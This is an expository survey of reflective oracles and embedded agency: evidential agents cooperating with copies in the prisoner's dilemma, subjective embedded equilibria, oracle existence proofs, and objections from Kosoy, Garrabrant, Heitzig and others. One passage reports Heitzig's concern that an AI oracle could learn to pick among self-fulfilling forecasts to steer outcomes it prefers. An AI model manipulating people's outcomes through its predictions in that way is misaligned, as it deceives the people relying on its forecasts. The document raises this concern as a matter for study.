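Meulemans and colleagues use the word "universe" for a probability distribution over whole histories a₁e₁a₂e₂…, in which the agent's actions a alternate with its percepts e. A universe λ therefore describes how the agent behaves as well as how its surroundings respond. The agent gives a prior weight w(λ) to each universe in some class and makes its forecasts with the mixture

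ρ = Σ w(λ) λ.

After a history h, the agent predicts its own next action with ρ(a | h) and the percept that follows action a with ρ(e | ha). To compute ρ(e | ha), the agent updates on a as well as on h. This update gives more weight to universes in which the agent was likely to choose a, and the opponents in those universes may differ from the opponents in others.

The agent follows the policy that maximises expected discounted reward when percepts have the probabilities ρ(e | ha). This is a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The one-round agents of 2015 followed causal decision theory. Here, a causal agent would update its beliefs about the world using its percepts but not its own choices.

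If the agent's policy and its surroundings are independent under the prior, the agent learns nothing about its surroundings by updating on its own action, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian player. Any new behavior therefore depends on a prior that links the two.

The argument for such priors is that similar agents make a universe simpler. Suppose a policy takes 100 bits to describe. A universe in which two agents both use it takes little more than 100 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 200. If a universe with a description length of K bits gets weight 2^(−K), the bound on total forecast error is about 69 for an agent whose prior accounts for the similarity and about 139 for one that treats the policies as independent. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every prior of this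 form links some policies to some environments, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

### Two copies in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a causal agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, as the 2015 agents did. An evidential agent that is certain it faces a copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates to get 2 rather than 1.

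Meulemans and colleagues also analyze a repeated version in which the players are copies but do not know it, and each cares only about the current round. Each player assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other has the same policy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution over policies.

Let p be the current probability that the other player is a copy, and c the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate next. If the agent cooperates, it expects cooperation in return with probability p + (1 − p)c. If it defects, that probability is (1 − p)c. The expected payoffs are

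- cooperate: 2(p + (1 − p)c),
- defect: 1 + 2(1 − p)c.

The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates once p is above 1/2.

Because the players really are copies, and break ties in the same fixed way, they make the same move in every round. Each match raises p. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn from the distribution defects in the first k rounds if the opponent does too. The copy hypothesis needs one such draw to explain k rounds of mutual defection, and the alternative needs two, so

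p = α / (α + (1 − α)m_k).

Suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of the distribution is on permanent defection, and nearly all the rest is on policies that defect for a while and then cooperate forever, with m_k = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k. Then p starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54 after one, two and three rounds. The copies defect three times and then cooperate forever. The distribution includes this policy, so the players have a grain of truth.

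If α is below 1/11, p never reaches 1/2 and the copies defect forever, so cooperation depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes favours a large α. Their argument is reasonable, but their theorem about 2^(−K) priors does not prove that two copies with such a prior will cooperate.

The reasoning can also go wrong against an opponent that is not a copy. An agent with α = 0.6 cooperates in the first round. If its opponent always cooperates, their actions match in every round, so the agent grows more confident that it faces a copy and never discovers that it could have earned 3 each round by defecting.

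### The subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues call the state that such players approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. It consists of a policy πᵢ and a mixture ρᵢ for each player i, such that

- πᵢ is a best reply to ρᵢ in the evidential sense just described, and
- ρᵢ gives player i's possible histories the same probabilities as actual play does.

In the ε-version, the probabilities a player gives to events may differ from the true ones by up to ε. The convergence theorem uses the same setting as Kalai and Lehrer's. If each player's mixture has a grain of truth and gives every history positive probability, then for every ε > 0 there is a round after which the players' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. The proof again uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the convergence of forecasts.

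In a Nash equilibrium, the other players' policies stay fixed while a player considers changing its own. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, a player may believe that if it had acted differently, the others would have too. Actual play cannot refute this belief, because the player never makes the other choice.

Since the player is certain not to make that choice, its beliefs about the result must be defined separately. Meulemans and colleagues take them as the limit of beliefs that give every action positive probability. For instance, a player in the one-round dilemma might believe that both cooperate with probability 1 − r and both defect with probability r. Under these beliefs, if the player defects, the other is certain to defect too, however small r is. As r goes to zero, cooperating remains the best reply, and the belief that both cooperate becomes correct. Mutual cooperation is therefore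 a subjective embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium does not hold for agents that treat their own choices as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which all players judge untried moves by one common distribution over universes. If the players use the same mixture, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

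When players must also learn the rules and their own payoffs, subjective embedded equilibrium excludes almost nothing, because any set of deterministic policies in any environment is such an equilibrium for some beliefs. As with the dogmatic priors in Matching Pennies, a player can believe that every deviation from its policy leads to disaster. In this setting, even an agent that keeps separate beliefs about itself can end up cooperating with its copy if it believes that the environment copies its move, since this belief produces the same forecasts as the correct one despite being wrong about the causes.

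### An oracle for a single predictor

The convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth, so the class of universes must include universes that contain such agents. Meulemans and colleagues first show that a reflective oracle provides such a class by adapting the machine that consults its own completed probabilities. They then introduce a different oracle, which answers questions about a single predictor.

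That predictor is the reflective universal inductor. Its hypotheses are machines that write out a history bit by bit and can use the new oracle. Let λ_M(h) be the probability that machine M's output begins with the string h, and let w_M be M's prior weight. The inductor is the mixture

ρ(h) = Σ w_M λ_M(h), with forecasts ρ(b | h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h).

A question to the oracle is a triple (b, p, h), which asks whether ρ gives the bit b a probability above p after the string h. The oracle must meet two conditions:

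- if ρ(b | h) > p, it answers 1 with probability 1;
- if ρ(b | h) < p, it answers 0 with probability 1.

When the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The conditions look like those for a reflective oracle, but a machine can query this oracle only about what the mixture of all machines predicts, not about another machine directly.

Suppose one machine has weight 0.2, queries the oracle on whether the first bit is 1 with probability above 1/2, and writes the opposite of the answer. Machines that write 1 have total weight 0.4, machines that write 0 have 0.3, and machines that run for ever without writing anything have 0.1. If the oracle always answered yes, ρ(1) would be 0.4, and if it always answered no, ρ(1) would be 0.6. Both answers would be wrong, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2, which makes ρ(1) equal to 0.5 and ρ(0) equal to 0.4. The remaining 0.1 is assigned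 to neither bit, whereas a reflective oracle would have to divide it between them.

### Why machines must limit their questions in advance

Meulemans and colleagues prove that this oracle exists for every prior that gives each machine positive weight and that a program can approximate from below. The theorem covers only restricted machines. For each bit, a machine must

1. compute a number N without using the oracle,
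2. ask the oracle at most N questions, and
3. write the bit.

N can be as large as the machine likes and can change from one bit to the next.

Some restriction is unavoidable. Let ρ(0) be the probability that the first bit is 0, and suppose a machine with weight 0.6 repeatedly queries the oracle about whether ρ(0) is above 1/2, writing 0 once the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. If x is below 1, the machine is certain to get a no eventually, so ρ(0) is at least 0.6 and the oracle should always answer yes. If x is 1, the machine never writes anything, so ρ(0) is at most 0.4 and the oracle should always answer no. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no value of x works.

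Now let the machine ask at most ten times and write 1 if every answer is yes. It writes 0 with probability 1 − x¹⁰, which changes smoothly with x. If the other machines contribute 0.3 to the probability of 0 whatever the oracle does, the oracle needs

0.3 + 0.6(1 − x¹⁰) = 0.5,

which gives x ≈ 0.96.

The existence proof needs this smoothness for every machine. The proof shows that λ_M(h) varies continuously with the oracle's answers by bounding the probability that a machine takes a long time to write h. The order of the three steps makes this bound possible. The machine computes N without the oracle, so we can choose a single time for all oracles by which that computation has almost certainly finished if it ever will. Only finitely many values of N then matter. For each value there are at most 2^N sequences of answers, and for each sequence we can choose a time by which nearly all the runs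 that will ever write the bit have done so.

The same time limit therefore works for all oracles. The probability of writing h within a time limit is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so it is continuous. As the time limit grows, these polynomials converge uniformly to λ_M(h), which is also continuous because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. The machine that asks until the answer is no has no such time limit, because it needs 1/(1 − x) questions on average, which grows without bound as x approaches 1.

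Reflective oracles need no limit on the questions a machine can ask. If the same machine asked a reflective oracle its question, the oracle could always answer yes and assign enough of the machine's missing probability to 0 to make that answer correct.

### The two oracles compared

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a question is about | The output of any one machine | The next bit predicted by one mixture |
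| Machines that never halt | The oracle assigns their missing probability to possible outputs | Their missing probability counts towards no output |
| Number of questions | Unlimited | Limited for each bit, before the first question |
| Planning horizon | Infinite | Finite, but it can grow over time |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Uniqueness | Not unique | Not unique for some priors |

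Meulemans and colleagues consider it a conceptual drawback that reflective oracles assign missing probability arbitrarily, because the assignment doesn't depend on how simple a hypothesis is. They concede that this does little harm to prediction. If the true universe never stops producing output, forecasts with a reflective oracle still converge, and the bound on total error still holds.

The limit on questions is a more serious restriction, because an agent that plans over an infinite horizon may need infinitely many answers to compare two actions exactly. With the new oracle, it has to look a fixed number of rounds ahead and accept a small error. About ten questions are enough to find the probability of one bit to within a thousandth, so the agent can calculate in advance how many it will need. Meulemans and colleagues let the horizon grow without limit and the error shrink to zero as the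 game goes on. They prove that agents of this kind also have a grain of truth and converge to a version of approximate equilibrium that allows for the players' different private histories.

The new oracle answers questions about one particular weighted mixture, so its definition includes the prior. Two players with different priors would need different oracles of this kind, but they can share a single reflective oracle, because each player can ask it about a machine that computes that player's mixture.

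Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior can have more than one reflective universal inductor, but a simple example shows that some priors do. A prior can give weight 0.6 to a machine that queries the oracle on whether the first bit is 1 with probability above 1/2, then writes 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the oracle answers yes, ρ(1) is at least 0.6, and if it answers no, ρ(1) is at most 0.4. Either answer is therefore correct once given, whatever the other machines do, and the fixed-point argument can supply the oracle's remaining answers in both cases. The new oracle can thus have more than one valid set of answers, as a reflective oracle can in a game with several equilibria.

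### Wyeth's evidential agents

Cole Wyeth, lead author of the 2025 proof for Bayesian players, was developing similar agents at about the same time. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts together, without an oracle. This agent's hypotheses do not cover the process that produces its actions.

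Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, the total probability the agent gives to the correct percepts falls to zero, although a person would see the pattern at once. They assume an adversary picks the actions, so they do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence itself. Rescaling the forecasts so that they always sum to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. A reflective oracle solves it more generally, because the agent's hypotheses then include its own policy.

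Wyeth (2025) took up that option in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, published in July, four months before the Google paper. Wyeth's agent uses a reflective oracle to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given the history and that action. Both papers therefore use a single joint prediction, evidential choice and a class that contains the agent's own policy. However, the main agent in the Google paper optimises all its future actions, while Wyeth's optimises only the present one, as Self-AIXI does.

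Wyeth prefers agents that predict their own actions because an agent may not control what it does later. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms corrupts its decisions. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. An agent that predicts its later actions from experience can learn to stay out.

The disadvantage is that the agent may distrust itself without good reason. In Wyeth's example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. But it is not sure it would choose to swim once it was in the water, so it may stay where it is and never find out.

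Wyeth tried to prove that enough initial trust in oneself leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but has since marked the theorem as broken because the proof fails for actions the agent would not normally take. Meulemans and colleagues confirm the difficulty by proving that, for any fixed planning horizon, there are a 2^(−K) prior and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The result covers Self-AIXI, so the technical condition in Catt and colleagues' convergence argument fails for some universal priors. An agent whose horizon keeps growing avoids the problem.

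The two lines of work seem to differ on how much joint prediction matters. Wyeth observes that a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures for policy and environment give every history the same probability up to a constant factor when a reflective oracle is available. A machine with the oracle can combine two separate predictors into a joint one or split a joint predictor in two, so each kind of agent has the other's forecasts among its hypotheses. Wyeth concludes that the choice makes surprisingly little difference, whereas in the Google paper cooperation between copies depends on joint prediction.

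Both can be right, because two mixtures whose probabilities differ by at most a constant factor can still make very different predictions about what happens when the agent takes an action it rarely takes. Suppose that, after long mutual cooperation, a joint mixture gives probability 0.001 to both players defecting next and 0.0001 to the agent defecting alone, while the separate mixtures give these outcomes probabilities 0.0001 and 0.001. No probability differs by more than a factor of ten. But the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects is 0.09 under the joint mixture and 0.91 under the separate ones. With the payoffs used above, defecting is worth about 1.2 under the joint mixture and 2.8 under the separate ones. Cooperating is worth about 2 under both, so the agent with the joint mixture cooperates and the agent with the separate mixtures defects.

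## Objections to a shared uncomputable oracle, 2016–2026

In every result so far about several agents with reflective oracles, the agents all share the same oracle. Soon after Leike and colleagues published their solution in 2016, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, called it the most serious attempt to date on the grain of truth problem. But she doubted that reflective oracles would lead to a final answer, because the agents must share an oracle, the oracle may be of little use outside games, and no program can compute it.

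### One oracle for every player

Suppose two players each choose action 1 or action 0. Both get 1 if they both choose action 1, both get 1/2 if they both choose action 0, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. Let s be the probability that the other player chooses action 1. Each player has the same payoffs as player 1 in the asymmetric Matching Pennies, so a reflective oracle must again return 1 to a player if s is above 1/3 and 0 if s is below 1/3, and it may randomise only if s is exactly 1/3. It can therefore return 1 to both players, return 0 to both, or return 1 to each with probability 1/3. These are the game's three Nash equilibria, and they are worth 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to each player.

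Suppose one player's oracle always returns 1 in this game and the other's always returns 0. Both oracles are reflective, because each gives correct answers about players who use it. Each player is certain that the other will make the same choice, but they choose differently and both get nothing.

Kosoy objects that a reflective oracle fixes an equilibrium for every possible game before anyone plays. She expects a realistic model to include some kind of negotiation, which would need its own assumptions to succeed. Real agents would also have to replace the oracle with something computable, and she sees every reason to expect many different replacements.

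The difficulty remains when the game is repeated. A Bayesian player's prior covers only policies that machines can compute with the player's own oracle. An opponent with a different oracle may use a policy outside this class, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies.

The classes for different oracles overlap. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if an ordinary program can estimate a probability distribution to any chosen precision, the distribution is in the class for every reflective oracle. A machine can sample from such a distribution without querying the oracle, and it halts after every history that can occur, so the oracle has no missing probability to assign. Every distribution is in the class for at least one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes all share any distributions that ordinary programs cannot estimate.

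A standard argument from computability theory suggests that if no program can estimate a distribution, some reflective oracle is no help in computing it. A program can rule out lists of oracle answers as it finds errors in them, and the lists that are never ruled out are the reflective oracles. Suppose one method computed the distribution correctly from every reflective oracle. An ordinary program could then run that method on all the candidate lists at once, wait until the results from the remaining lists agreed, and so compute the distribution without an oracle. Since no program can do this, every method fails for some reflective oracle. We can then narrow the set of oracles one method at a time to find a single oracle for which they all fail.

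If this is right, the common part leaves out the policies that matter most. By Nachbar's theorem, no ordinary program computes a near-best reply to such a broad prior in Matching Pennies. Each near-best reply would then be missing from the class of at least one reflective oracle. Kosoy suggested looking for a natural family of oracles that can all compute one another's agents, at least approximately, which would solve the problem if such a family exists.

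Wyeth and colleagues concede much of this. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. But Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the critical assumption that all players use the same oracle. They suggest an exception for an agent that predicts itself, which can sensibly use one oracle for itself and its surroundings. Its forecasts should still converge if the surroundings use no oracle, provided that the class contains those surroundings. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle.

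A culture coordinates players only in familiar games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, whereas a reflective oracle does so in every game that anyone could describe. A better defence may be that other theories need the same assumption. Anyone who predicts a Nash equilibrium in the coordination game assumes that both players somehow expect the same one, and Nachbar had already concluded that players' beliefs must be partly coordinated before the game starts. The oracle makes this assumption explicit but does not explain where the coordination comes from.

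### Choosing a better oracle

If players have to share an oracle, it could be chosen to give them good outcomes. *reflective oracles and superationality* examined early on whether agents with reflective oracles could do better than Nash equilibrium. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed giving every program a utility function and choosing a reflective oracle whose results are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the coordination game, this oracle has to return 1 to both players.

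Garrabrant's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that each cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and a cooperative oracle would select 1. The oracle's answers must still match what the programs do, so it can select only among consistent answers, and agents that play best replies would still defect.

Ordinary Pareto optimality does not rule out any reflective oracle. For every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, so any change of oracle makes some program worse off. For example, a jailer who takes no part in a prisoner's dilemma but wants both prisoners to defect is worse off under an oracle that leads them to cooperate. Garrabrant proposes ignoring the jailer because the prisoners' programs never query the oracle about him.

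Garrabrant stopped working on the series because a co-author was writing it up as a formal paper. He later pointed a reader who could not find the paper to Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who had continued the work. In Diffractor's version, a change of oracle counts as an improvement for a player if it

- makes that player better off,
- makes nobody on whom the player depends worse off, and
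- leaves everyone who does not depend on the player unaffected.

The last condition is needed because every game uses the same oracle, and a better result in one game should not worsen the result in an unrelated one. The jailer depends on the prisoners, but they do not depend on him, so the change can go ahead even if it makes him worse off.

Diffractor announced a theorem that some reflective oracle is optimal in this sense for every self-contained game with finitely many players, but left out the proofs because they were long. Another theorem gives a cooperative oracle for each Pareto-optimal point among a game's consistent results. This theorem requires every player's policy to vary continuously with the other players' probabilities, and best replies do not vary continuously. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes an obstacle to dropping this condition.

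The definition of dependence is also crude. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, even if the answer makes no difference. A prisoner's wishes would therefore count in full if his program made a single irrelevant query about the jailer. A commenter on a later post in the same series objected that this makes dependence too binary, and Garrabrant himself called the definition clunky.

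Pareto optimality does not select a single oracle. Suppose two friends are choosing between seeing a film and staying in. The first gets a payoff of 2 if they see the film together and 1 if they stay in together. The second gets 1 from the film and 2 from staying in, and both get 0 if they go to different places. Both ways of spending the evening together are Pareto optimal, so two cooperative oracles can differ on where the friends will meet.

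Garrabrant hoped to handle such conflicts through bargaining, with each player deciding separately what is fair. Suppose one player proposes how to split 100 dollars, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder considers 50 dollars fair and refuses an offer of x dollars, where x is below 50, with probability (50 − x)/(100 − x). The proposer then expects

(100 − x) × (1 − (50 − x)/(100 − x)) = 50 dollars,

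and so gains nothing by being greedy. An offer of 40 dollars meets with refusal one time in six, which leaves the proposer with 50 dollars on average and the responder with about 33. A deal therefore remains likely when the players disagree a little about fairness. This comes closer to the negotiation that Kosoy wanted, but Garrabrant says that the question of what is fair to each player is still wide open.

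### Reporting every answer at once

Heitzig removes the oracle's choice in a related setting, where one person asks a question and the answer affects the outcome. In the start-up example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all correct announcements, and he worries that an AI system could learn to choose among them to bring about outcomes it prefers.

His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead, by a rule fixed in advance. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. Someone who hears C may narrow it down to any smaller set C′ and act on that, so Heitzig requires

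C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Under this condition, every value in C would result from some reading of the answer, and no reading leads to a value outside C. Several sets may qualify, and the oracle reports the smallest. A smallest set always exists, because enlarging C can only enlarge the right-hand side, and a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a smallest solution in that case. The simpler requirement that f(C) belong to C would not guarantee one, because the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it but have no members in common.

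The calculation starts from f(∅), the probability of success if the oracle refuses to answer. Suppose this baseline is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would change the probability to 0.31, and announcing 0.31 would change it to 0.23. Repeating this step gives a sequence that approaches 0.1. Heitzig proves that an oracle restricted to intervals reports the whole range from the baseline to this limit, here 0.1 to 0.4. The proof assumes that a higher announcement never lowers the probability, that small changes in the announcement have small effects, and that announcing a range never produces a probability beyond those its individual values would produce. The oracle can finish the calculation in finitely many steps by rounding the ends of the interval outwards to a fixed number of decimals.

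The last assumption can fail if the founder is also unsettled by wide ranges. In Heitzig's worked example of such a founder, if the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest consistent one contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points above that.

This rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but the answer now depends heavily on the baseline. The answer omits 0.9 because the baseline of 0.4 is below the unstable value of 0.8. With a baseline of 0.85, the oracle would have reported 0.85 to 0.9. Heitzig's alternative rule includes every self-consistent value, which gives 0.1 to 0.9 in his example. A set this wide favours no outcome, but it would not help two players who need to agree on one. Under the baseline rule, the players would still have to share a baseline, because repeated best replies in the coordination game lead to action 1 from a baseline of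 0.4 and to action 0 from 0.3.

### Environments more complex than the agent

Kosoy argued that another player is only one example of an environment at least as complex as the agent. An agent in the real world meets many other such environments, and she could not see which of them, apart from games, would require a reflective oracle. If hardly any do, an AI system might surpass people at proving theorems and inventing nanotechnology but still fail miserably at games, unless it were specially designed to deal with other players. Kosoy thought it more likely that one broad ability covers both kinds of task.

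Her alternative begins with incomplete models. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible event, while an incomplete model is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy some constraints. This set must be convex. For instance, the model "the second bit differs from the first" allows 01 and 10 in any proportion. An agent that cannot simulate an equally powerful opponent may still notice such a regularity in the opponent's play.

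An agent with an incomplete model cannot maximise expected reward, because the distributions in its model give different expectations. Kosoy proposed using the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have received and the reward the agent's policy receives.

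In the coordination game, a player who knows nothing about the other chooses action 1 with some probability r. If the other chooses action 1, the regret is 1 − r. If the other chooses action 0, the regret is 1/2 − (1 − r)/2 = r/2. If the other randomizes, the regret is never more than the larger of these two, so the rule sets 1 − r = r/2, which gives r = 2/3. Two players who follow it earn 4/9 + (1/9)(1/2) = 1/2 each on average, compared with 1 with a good common oracle and 0 when their oracles disagree.

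A more cautious rule would maximise the worst possible payoff. Here it gives r = 1/3, and two players who follow it get only 1/3 each. Kosoy at first rejected this rule because it can leave an agent with no reason to prefer any action. For example, if any of several slot machines might stop paying, the agent's worst possible payoff is zero whichever it plays, so the rule doesn't favour a machine that has paid well so far. Minimax regret makes the agent try the machines and favour the better ones.

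If the agent reapplies the regret rule after each observation, it may abandon its original plan, so Kosoy requires it to fix the whole policy in advance. She soon returned to the worst-case rule, whose mathematics is simpler, as a first step towards results about games. *towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* sketches another approach that uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

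In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy connected the problem of environments outside an agent's hypotheses with embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the physical world. Classical reinforcement learning theory treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel, and leaves out the physical world.

### Learning part of a pattern

The best reply to this objection came in 2026, when Kusum found a use for reflective oracles in plain forecasting. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may come from a process that no program can simulate. A good forecaster should learn to predict the even-numbered bits, but Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to. They used the forecaster's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered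 bits so that the probability it gives to the correct even-numbered bit never settles close to 1.

With a reflective oracle, the forecaster ξ succeeds. Kusum compares it with a hypothesis ν that gives probability 1 to the correct bit wherever the rule applies and copies ξ's forecast everywhere else. A machine with the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts, so ν is in the class. Therefore ξ(h) ≥ 2^(−k) ν(h) for every history h, where k is the length in bits of a description of ν. At odd positions the two forecasts are equal and cancel. If pₜ is the probability that ξ gives to the correct bit at an even position t, then

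Σ ln(1/pₜ) ≤ k ln 2.

For k = 20, the sum is at most 13.9, so ξ gives the correct even bit a probability below 0.9 at most 131 times, whatever the odd bits are. The argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because the hypotheses in its class cannot compute its forecasts. The property that lets a player's prior include its opponent is therefore also useful for prediction outside games.

Kusum extends the argument to rules that give only a range for the probability of the next bit. If the rule says 0.6 to 0.8 and ξ says 0.9, then ν uses the nearest allowed value, 0.8. Since the true probability is in the range, 0.8 is the better forecast. Let dₜ be the distance between ξ's forecast and the range in round t. If a program can compute the ends of the range from the history, then

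2E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ k ln 2.

With k = 100, the forecaster can expect to miss the range by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,470 rounds. These rules are incomplete models in Kosoy's sense, so a reflective forecaster can learn many partial regularities without giving up Bayesian reasoning.

The forecasts are also calibrated on every sequence. Among the rounds with forecasts near 0.7, for example, the share of 1s approaches the average forecast if there are enough such rounds. The average must give gradually less weight to forecasts near the edge of the chosen range. Calibration holds even against an adversary that always produces the bit to which ξ assigns the lower probability. If ξ kept forecasting values well below 1/2, every bit in those rounds would be 1, which would contradict calibration. The same argument applies above 1/2. The forecasts must therefore gather around 1/2, and about half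 the bits must be 1s.

Kusum's results answer much of Kosoy's objection, although there are other ways to learn partial rules. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction also learns every computable rule that fixes certain bits exactly, if its forecasts are rescaled to sum to 1. It is still unknown whether it learns probabilistic rules. In 2017 Kosoy proved that a forecaster can converge to incomplete models of a more general kind. Kusum's results cover only forecasting, not how an agent should act on a rule that leaves most of the world unspecified.

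Kusum also asks whether a single predictor could replace the oracle. Any hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts is in the reflective class, but it is unclear whether every hypothesis in the class can be computed this way. Dominance alone does not ensure it, because for any predictor that gives every finite sequence a positive probability, there is another whose probabilities are always within a factor of two of the first's but which no program can compute from the first.

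Kusum therefore builds a predictor that stores the forecasts of all the hypotheses at the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each of these places holds one forecast p, made by one hypothesis after one history, and the new predictor's own forecast there is 1/3 + p/3. If p is 0.6, the new predictor's forecast is 0.533…, and a program recovers p as 3 × 0.533… − 1 = 0.6. A sequence passes through at most one of these places, because each place ends at the sequence's first 0. The new predictor therefore gives every history at least a third of the probability that ξ gives it, so it is still dominant.

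From the forecasts of Kusum's predictor, a program can compute all members of the reflective class, and only those. Kusum's theory centres on a single predictor, as does the theory of the reflective universal inductor by Meulemans and colleagues. But Kusum's predictor depends on the oracle used to build it, so players who wanted to share a predictor would still have to agree on an oracle.

### Oracles with a time limit

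Kosoy considered uncomputability the least serious of her objections, because bounded versions of the oracle seemed possible and she had no practical version of her own agents either. Leike and colleagues described a program that approximates an oracle, but there is no known limit on its remaining error, so an agent that must act by a deadline needs another method.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* considers an oracle that answers only questions about machines that finish quickly. The obvious limit, a number of steps that depends on the length of the machine's input, restricts almost nothing. Suppose a machine receives a number n, simulates some long computation for n steps, and, if the computation has not finished, asks the oracle what the same machine would output for 2ⁿ. If n starts at 10, the time allowed grows to 1,024 steps and then to about 10³⁰⁸, though each question takes little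 time to write down. To answer such questions, the oracle would have to determine the result of every computation that halts.

The solution is to set one step limit for the whole chain of questions. If the original machine is limited to a million steps, so is every machine it asks about, and every machine those machines ask about. Only finitely many questions are then short enough to ask, and consistent answers to them correspond to an equilibrium of a finite game. A program can find these answers, at least approximately, by trying possibilities. A commenter thought the existence proof was not rigorous but expected it to work.

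A bounded oracle would still be very powerful. It could extend a short computation into a long one, much as a line of people can finish a long calculation if each does a few steps and passes the sheet on. It could also search an enormous number of possibilities at once. Suppose a machine guesses a 20-bit password at random and outputs 1 only if the guess is correct. If a correct password exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least about one in a million; otherwise, it never does. Asking the oracle once whether this probability is above one in two million therefore reveals whether a correct password exists.

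The oracle's power makes it unlikely that any program could answer the questions quickly. Results on the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria also suggest this, because the oracle's answers to the one-round agents of 2015 form an equilibrium, so a fast bounded oracle would find equilibria quickly.

In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that approximating an equilibrium to high precision is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which includes finding the approximate fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists for these problems. Good equilibria are probably even harder to find, since Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to tell whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives both players at least a certain amount. *Distributed Cooperation* describes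 a procedure that reaches a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but the procedure may not be fast.

These results concern the hardest cases. Linear programming quickly solves two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as Matching Pennies, if the game is small enough to write out in full. Even these games are a problem when they are long, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

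Bounded versions also make it harder for players to share an oracle. Two agents could both run the search program that Leike and colleagues described and still act on different oracles, because its provisional answers can change. If one agent stops while the answer for the coordination game is 0, and the other stops after the program has backtracked and changed it to 1, both get nothing. The agents would have to agree on both the program and when to stop it.

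## Which restrictions the proofs justify and which avoid the problem

No one seems to have published a reading of reflective oracles, or of the theory of idealised agents more generally, in Lakatos's terms, so the classification here is this reference's own. Counterexamples had refuted two claims. The first was that an ideal reasoner can deduce what any opponent will do, which fails for two programs playing Matching Pennies. The second was that Bayesian players with broad priors will come to predict each other, which Nachbar, Foster and Young, and the dogmatic priors of 2016 all called into question. Work since 2015 has restored a version of each claim by adding conditions, and Lakatos's four tests can distinguish the conditions that repair a proof from those that only exclude a counterexample.

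### Random answers at the threshold

When asked whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, a reflective oracle may answer at random only if that probability is exactly p. Random answers are allowed because of the liar machine, M = 1 − O(M, p), which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Without them, the proof that reflective oracles exist could not use Kakutani's theorem, which requires the set of permitted answers to be convex.

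The rule therefore passes the first test, and more convincingly than Cauchy's conditions did. A polyhedron can violate Cauchy's conditions and still obey Euler's formula, but the result here cannot hold without random answers. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, any deterministic answer about the liar machine creates a paradox.

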